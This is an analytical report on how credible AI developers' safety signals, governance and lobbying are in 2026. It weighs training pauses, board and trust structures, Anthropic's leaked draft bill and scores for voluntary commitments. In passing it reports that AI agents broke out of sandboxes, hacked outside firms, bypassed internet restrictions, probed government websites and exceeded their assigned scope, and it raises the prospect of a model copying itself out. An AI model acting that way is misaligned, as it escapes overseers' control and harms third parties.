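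Anthropic's listing may have weakened its signals in this way. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If a late model cost it 5 per cent of those sales, it would lose about $390 million. The company was worth about $1.4 trillion at the close of trading on the day it announced the delay, so if its share price had risen just 0.03 per cent, its shareholders would have gained more than that. The shares actually rose 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic at the close, which forced index funds to buy. A delay that permanently lost customers to a rival would also cost much more than $390 million.

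Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They distinguish four kinds of costly signal, illustrated below with examples from 2026.

| Kind of signal | How the cost arises | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise makes it costly to act otherwise later | Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely |
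| Sunk costs | The developer pays at the start and cannot recover the money | Sales lost while a finished model stays off the market |
| Instalment costs | The developer keeps paying for as long as it keeps the commitment | A 14-day wait after each new frontier model |
| Reducible costs | The developer pays at the start but can earn some of it back | Product engineers moved to security work that later protects the product |

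Spending that a company can later recoup is usually the weakest evidence that it cares about the public, because a company that cared only about its product might make the same investment.

### The delays and pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training or products during 2026. The table asks the same four questions about each act.

| Act | Who can verify it | What it cost | Can the company reverse it? | Would it have happened anyway? |
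|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | Anyone can see that the model is not on sale | Sales and part of a lead of several months | Yes, and it did | Less clearly than the others |
| Anthropic's summer training pauses | Mainly Anthropic | Several weeks of some training, and new product features | Yes | Probably, after security failures |
| OpenAI's August pause | Mainly OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | Yes, and it did | Probably, after the Hugging Face attack |
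| OpenAI's September pause | Mainly OpenAI | Training and use of its most capable models | Yes | Probably, after further incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anyone can see that it did not go on sale in October | Sales of a new flagship model | Yes | Perhaps, because the product had a serious fault |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Anthropic, and evaluators if it shows them its plans | At least six weeks on one training run | Yes | Not because of any known incident |
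| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No known outside check | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capability research | Yes | No |

The summer's pauses are the weakest evidence of either company's intentions. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This was a serious response, but a company with no concern for the public would also want to stop its agents from breaking into other firms and exposing it to lawsuits.

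OpenAI's pauses raise the same doubt. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, the company halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training and tool use more widely for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed internet restrictions, while AP linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. In either case, OpenAI was reacting to a failure. Outsiders could learn more from how long it continued a pause after fixing the immediate fault.

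OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Outsiders could confirm that the model was not released, but not why. The decision must have been expensive, but many business customers would refuse to use an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a purely commercial company might have shelved the model too.

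Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence of restraint. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei estimated in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model was dangerous to sell, but customers wanted it. The Next Web notes that Anthropic later released it anyway, but by then the company had lost months of sales. A shortage of computing capacity could also explain part of the wait, and no one could settle that without the company's records.

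The pretraining delay is harder to assess. Amodei says that it was a precaution rather than a reaction to an incident, and that he will extend it if safety work falls behind. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, but also that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal liability, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, which any company would want to do, although not every company would postpone training to do it.

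Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems by delaying for six weeks. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, so a complete six-week stop would have given up what used to be 12 weeks of progress. But smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His estimate doesn't cover sales, but it suggests that the delay put less of Anthropic's lead at risk than six weeks would imply.

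By the same model, the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic applied it throughout the time when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of wide ranges. The company would have to accept the delay again with each new model, and a rival in a hurry would be unlikely to do the same. The wait would therefore be a good signal if outsiders could check it.

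As things stand, they cannot, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the safety-work exemption. The problem goes beyond one company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether a model there is training its successor or answering questions about recipes. Someone would have to inspect the records of what each model did during the 14 days. METR, which now has access close to an employee's at Anthropic and will publish its risk assessments, could in principle do this if Anthropic let it see the records and report any breach.

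### Why a sincere promise may not survive

All of these acts were reversible, so their value as promises depends on what each company will want later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, defending them is the better policy, and people who foresee this will build.

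A promise to pause can fail for the same reason. It may help a developer recruit cautious researchers and persuade legislators to leave the matter to the company. Once the researchers have joined and the legislators have moved on, the developer has had most of the benefit, but keeping the promise still costs money. A rival's new model or a large payment to a computing supplier adds to the pressure to break it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, although by most accounts its founders take the risks of AI seriously. It also promises to stop if AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect that Amodei would recognise that point.

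Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing discretion with rules that are hard to change. A company can attempt something similar by giving another body power over its decisions, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in charge, with a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a pending sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five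 days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Toner was one of those directors. The New York Times reported that Altman had earlier complained to her about *Decoding Intentions*, which praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude chatbot and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT. Altman's dismissal did not directly test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed him because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the loss of trust is hard to separate from concerns about safety.

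The board clearly had the legal power to act, but it failed because employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. A board that tried to stop a profitable model could face the same threat, unless staff agreed with it or no rival could hire them.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI accepted that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety matters, and that a safety committee can halt a release. Public officials now have grounds to intervene, which makes this commitment firmer than the one that failed in 2023. They would still find it difficult to judge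 from outside whether the committee should have stopped a particular model.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power to choose a majority of the directors than it first appears to have. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, while the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

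Suppose the trustees concluded that a new model was unsafe and the chief executive wanted to release it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they could not dismiss him themselves and would have to act through the board. They could replace their three directors with people willing to overrule him, but those directors would need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sided with the founders and the committee refused to remove that person, the trust would lose four to three. Even with a majority, the trust might not prevail. If the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz believes, a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board would have a legal route at Anthropic.

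The founders are better protected against investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote their controlling share, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders on most matters. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps them resist investors, because its directors may weigh considerations other than price. By contrast, the law professor Stavros Gadinis recalls in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner.

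These arrangements let managers hold back a model at the shareholders' expense, but do much less to restrain managers who want to release one. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, they preserve the founders' discretion, so anyone who relies on these arrangements still depends on the founders' future judgement. The founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a high share price, though they might want money to give away as much as they would want money to keep.

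Delaware law provides some outside enforcement, but only by shareholders, so a member of the public who fears an accident but owns no shares cannot bring a case under it. A group holding at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock, or about 19,000 Anthropic shares at the price on 30 November, can sue if directors fail to balance their duties. Courts generally defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit.

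For now, the founders hold most of the power to decide what restraint requires, even though the structure is supposed to guarantee their own restraint. The trust will have the largest say once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed. Mowshowitz doubts that it would then put AI safety first, because he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance.

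## What developers ask for in public and what they lobby for

A speech in favour of regulation commits a developer to very little, but a letter to a legislator or a draft bill can change what the law requires. An outsider can take four steps to check whether a company asks for the same rules in public as it does when lobbying.

1. Break the public statement into clauses: which developers the rule covers, who tests their models, who pays the testers, who can stop a model and on what evidence, and what happens to state laws.
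2. Collect what the same company did on the same issue at around the same time, including its letters, draft text, lobbying disclosures, lawsuits and political spending.
3. Mark each clause as matching, weaker, stronger or missing.
4. For each gap, look for an innocent explanation and for evidence that would support it.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a legislator | Which clauses the company disliked and what wording it wanted | What its lobbyists asked for in meetings |
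| Draft bill | What the company was ready to see become law | Whether it would have preferred something stricter |
| Lobbying disclosure | How much the company spent, and on which bills | Whether it supported or opposed them |
| Election spending report | Who gave, who benefited and how much | Which clause the donor cared about |
| Lawsuit | Which law the company wanted a court to block | What it would have accepted instead |

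Lobbying disclosures are the easiest of these records to find, but they reveal little about what developers lobby for. OpenAI's reports show that it spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, but not what it asked for. Election spending can be just as hard to interpret. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but he has so many other interests that the total doesn't show his views on AI safety rules.

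### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels, 2023

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. A month later, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. In it, OpenAI objected to proposals that could have put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, its language model at the time, in the Act's high-risk category. That category carries duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers might use the model in high-risk ways.

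The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act gave makers of foundation models lighter duties than the high-risk label would have imposed. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against that label, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

OpenAI's two positions are compatible. It wrote the European paper before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, and the licence was meant for more powerful models. Someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that much stronger systems would need a licence. But a company protecting its sales would also ask for light rules on the product it already sells and strict ones on products nobody has built yet.

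Altman's later statements are harder to reconcile with his request for a licensing agency. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The licensing agency he had requested would have had much the same power. He made this reversal in public, so a company's public statements are worth comparing with one another as well as with its lobbying.

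### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the main developers all responded to the same bill, California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

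Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted him to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, restrict lawsuits brought before any harm occurred, and let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan. Wiener accepted many of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. The amendments weakened enforcement, but Anthropic had named the clauses it disliked, proposed replacements, and moved towards support after Wiener made changes.

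OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any specific provision. OpenAI could have proposed amendments while still preferring a federal law. Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice OpenAI preferred no binding law to this one, a year after its chief executive had called for licensing.

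Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta objected that it might hold developers of open-weight models responsible for what other people did with modified versions, which would discourage companies from releasing such models. This objection matched both Meta's public case for open models and its business strategy at the time. Musk, whose own company would have had to comply, wrote that California should "probably pass" the bill.

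Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, so OpenAI's main argument does not seem to have persuaded him. The letters don't show whether lobbying influenced him in other ways.

### Preemption and the 2026 elections

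In 2025 the dispute moved to federal preemption of state AI laws. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from those laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congress then considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

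The industry then turned to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future (2025), a network launched in August 2025, says it aims to elect people who will advance a "consistent national regulatory framework", and has raised $125 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) attributes $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. On the other side, two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, created Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Hadas Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

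| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Main link to a developer | Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
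| New York primary of Alex Bores, who lost | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The spending figures and results, reported by NDTV Profit, do not show which network influenced voters more. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, which raised its success rate. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on the Bores race but lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that found only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

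The Bores race suggests that Leading the Future's donors wanted weak federal rules. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, and that the network's advertisement claimed his approach would "crush innovation". But he was running for Congress, where he would have worked on federal law, so donors who objected only to a patchwork of state rules had little reason to keep him out.

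OpenAI can answer that Brockman, its president, gave his own money, and a private donation does not establish company policy. But the donation is reasonable evidence of what one of OpenAI's two most senior leaders wanted, and he later signed the company's call for limits on superintelligence. The developers say they are independent of these political groups, although OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times.

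Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Meta had created its own super PAC to fight state AI rules and put $65 million into the midterms, then took back $25 million, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Either donor may have changed their mind about regulation, or may have noticed that AI money had become a liability. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning seats by campaigning against the industry and its donors.

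Anthropic's spending matched its public support for stricter rules. Public First also helped to elect Wiener, the author of SB 1047, sending $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Anthropic thus helped to elect a legislator who had wanted stronger enforcement than it did. This spending is better evidence of its intentions than a speech, but does not show which clauses it would accept. Neither network is fully transparent, because both can use nonprofit groups that do not have to name their donors.

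### Anthropic's framework, draft bill and November essay

In October 2026 a leak revealed which clauses Anthropic was asking for. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed that it had written the draft, as Sacks had claimed.

The table compares the draft with two public positions. The first is Anthropic's June framework and its accompanying essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The second is Amodei's essay of 30 November, which Parekh (2026) summarises clause by clause in *AI*. The table takes the draft's terms mainly from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and from critics who read the leaked text.

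| Clause | June framework and essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal law may displace them only in specific functions, and only if it is at least as strong as the framework | Displaces state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law is mainly a floor, and states may go further in most areas |
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | A government agency or evaluators that it licenses, plus embedded evaluators |
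| When the government may block a model | When it finds unacceptable risk, in light of outside testing | When a judge accepts that there is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | When the model's safeguards do not match its capabilities |
| What it may block | Release | Release and internal use | Release and training |

The draft would override state law on subjects close to those in the June framework, which named catastrophic-risk testing, evaluator licensing and related reporting. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* made preemption conditional on a strong federal law. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's standard it should not displace any state law. He supports state regulation and lost his race to industry-funded opposition, but anyone can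 check his argument by comparing the two texts.

The draft also seems to go beyond the subjects listed in June. Nathan Calvin, one of several readers quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found a provision that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders to suspend a model. If he read it correctly, a state that foresaw a catastrophe would have to wait for the federal government to act. The November essay suggests the opposite.

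The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one at the same fee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also objected that evaluators would not need a government licence. He argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

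Amodei had written in June that the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators, so registration alone was a step back. But Bullock credits the draft with employing evaluators on a continuing basis and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. By November Amodei was asking for licences again.

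In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's draft bill left out automated research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model over any of the other three risks, and no other federal agency could suspend one. According to Calvin, the department would also have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

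Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties in its draft bill from California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that a developer must assess and report. In the draft, they determine when the government may intervene. That makes them a much harder threshold to meet, because regulators usually need less evidence to demand a report than to shut something down.

Like Anthropic's draft, the rival FRONTIER Act reserves its emergency powers for imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is when review happens. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, describes the FRONTIER Act as letting officials restrict a model first and face review afterwards. Anthropic's draft requires them to go to a judge first. Even a short wait for a hearing could matter if a model had already begun to copy itself to outside computers.

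The draft would require a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so Mowshowitz overstates his case when he complains that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything. He points out that the attack caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths, but the government could use its blocking power based on the risk of such harm, before it occurs. Officials would still have struggled to prove after that attack that a catastrophe was imminent.

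Amodei's November proposal is much stronger than either earlier text. Parekh reads it as letting an agency stop developers from training a model that is too capable for its safeguards, even without imminent danger, and calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics the weekend after the leak. He said lawmakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, so the company had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to put newer ideas, such as slowing the pace of development, into legal language.

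He promised several revisions. Anthropic would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. It would look at stricter incident reporting, propose requirements for evaluators and consider how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. He also said it was time to reconsider the harm threshold. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does.

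Anthropic had a recent reason to fear such abuse, because the government's export restrictions had cut off access to two of the company's models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act but thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers if one does not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first. A company worried about either political abuse or lost sales would want a judge to decide, so this clause does not show which concern motivated Anthropic.

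The lack of licences for evaluators in Anthropic's bill is more telling. Licensing evaluators doesn't give officials the power to halt a model. Hostile officials could license only the evaluators they liked, but independent standards and appeals could reduce that danger. Leaving licences out mainly helps developers who want an undemanding evaluator. Anthropic may not have wanted one for itself, but its bill would have let every competitor choose one.

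The November essay fulfils some of Cimino's promises in principle. It came after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which made a weak federal law harder to pass and a strict position less risky to take. Amodei calls the essay an early outline. Whether Anthropic's next draft contains the licences, the wider blocking power and the narrower preemption will show whether its lobbying has changed.

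### What the other developers want now

OpenAI also came to support stricter regulation during 2026. Its June framework gave outside evaluators no power to block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out. In July, even after the Hugging Face attack, the company still opposed direct government regulation of AI models and preferred independent industry bodies, according to Inc. Russia. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. By mid-September its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuseonx, which cites the Washington Examiner.

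This is some evidence that OpenAI's lobbying changed along with its public statements. But "provisions" could mean the duties on developers, the preemption of state laws or both. Preemption was the most disputed part of an earlier draft by the same two representatives. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption clause. A company could support such a bill for its safety rules or for its preemption of state laws. The letters or suggested edits that OpenAI's lobbyists handed over would show which clauses they wanted.

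The memo that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November is too general to compare with a bill. They want developers to prove that safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh adds that they name no role for government. OpenAI published this proposal, which could work without any law, twelve weeks after asking for mandatory rules. The proposal is compatible with that request if it describes what the rules should contain, but it gives legislators nothing to enforce.

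Google has offered little to compare. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. Hassabis has also proposed an industry standards body. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) described Amodei's November plan as more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

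Musk's record is less consistent. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that in May he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against a draft executive order that included a 90-day government review of new models, and that the White House shelved it. Trump's June order made review voluntary instead. Musk later answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". The summer's break-ins happened between his lobbying and this endorsement, so he may have changed his mind. He could show this by supporting a mandatory review now.

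In April xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, according to *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* on the blog lockestep1776. The law dealt mainly with discrimination in uses such as hiring and lending, so a company could oppose it and still want strict tests for dangerous frontier models.

### Innocent explanations

Compromise could explain some of the weak clauses in Anthropic's draft. Cimino points out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation, so a bill with no preemption might fail. That would justify a concession on state laws. Compromise is a weaker explanation for the high bar for blocking models, since the FRONTIER Act already had a stronger emergency power and sponsors from both parties. Mowshowitz also objects that a company that opens negotiations with a compromise is likely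 to end up with less. If particular lawmakers demanded the weaker clauses, Anthropic could disclose that.

New evidence explains the longer trend well. Models were weaker in 2024, when Anthropic resisted lawsuits before any harm had occurred, and by June 2026 its own Mythos model had shown that the cyber danger was real. But new evidence does not explain the October draft, which came after AI agents had broken into several companies and was weaker on blocking and licensing than Anthropic's position before the break-ins.

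A company that says it objects only to a bill's details is most believable when it identifies the clause it objects to and proposes a replacement. Anthropic did both in its letter on SB 1047, and Meta at least identified a clause. OpenAI mainly gave a reason to wait for Congress. A company that keeps supporting regulation in general but opposing each specific bill deserves less benefit of the doubt each time.

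When a developer's lobbying matches its public statements, that is evidence that the developer is sincere, but not that the policies it favors are good. Meta, for example, is among the developers whose words and actions on state laws match most closely, and it has consistently opposed those laws.

| Company | Public position | Recorded action | Degree of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency for powerful models (2023) | Argued in 2022 against treating GPT-3 as high-risk in Europe | Partial: the paper was earlier and about a weaker model |
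| OpenAI | Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier safety (2024) | Opposed SB 1047; its president later funded a network that helped keep Bores out of Congress | Close on state laws, doubtful on strong federal ones |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules (September 2026) | Reportedly lobbied for provisions of the FRONTIER Act | Apparently close, but the provisions are unknown |
| Anthropic | Stricter AI regulation | Gave about $40 million to Public First Action | Close |
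| Anthropic | Power to block unsafe models, authorised evaluators and narrow preemption (June 2026) | Circulated a bill with a high bar for blocking, no licences and broader preemption | Weak on blocking and licences, partial on preemption |
| Google | Amodei's call for a slower pace is right in direction (2026) | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Too little detail to judge |
| Meta | Against state AI rules and liability that deters open models | Opposed SB 1047; put a net $40 million into the midterms | Close |
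| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047 (2024) and Amodei's call for a slower pace (2026) | Musk reportedly lobbied against a 90-day federal review (May 2026) | Weak, unless the summer's incidents changed his mind |

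## Whether developers keep their voluntary safety promises

Some of the promises developers make about their own conduct are so loosely worded that nobody could show a breach. Evaluators therefore need to score how specific a promise is before they score whether the company kept it.

### How to score a promise

A promise is more useful if it names a specific act or amount, sets a date, lets outsiders see whether the company delivered, assigns someone to check, and attaches a consequence to failure. The table applies these criteria to two promises. One is among the eight commitments made to the White House by 16 companies, most of which signed on in 2023. The other is a promise companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

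| Question | "Empowering trust and safety teams" (White House) | Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | No. It could mean a budget, a veto or a new job title | Mostly. The document must set risk thresholds and say what happens if a model reaches them |
| Is it dated? | No | Yes, by the next summit, in February 2025 |
| Can outsiders check it? | Only by choosing their own definition | Yes, by looking for the document |
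| Who has the job of checking? | Nobody | Nobody, though researchers keep count |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Bad publicity |

Breaches of the Seoul promise are on record because compliance can be checked. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, never published a framework. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months late.

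It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety document, but the document may not protect anyone. The Seoul signatories also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Keeping that pledge would do far more for public safety, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

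*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53 per cent.

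The Seoul frameworks did worse, partly because the test was harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

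The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The last column of the table gives each company's overall grade.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
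| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | None published | Not graded |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% | Not graded |
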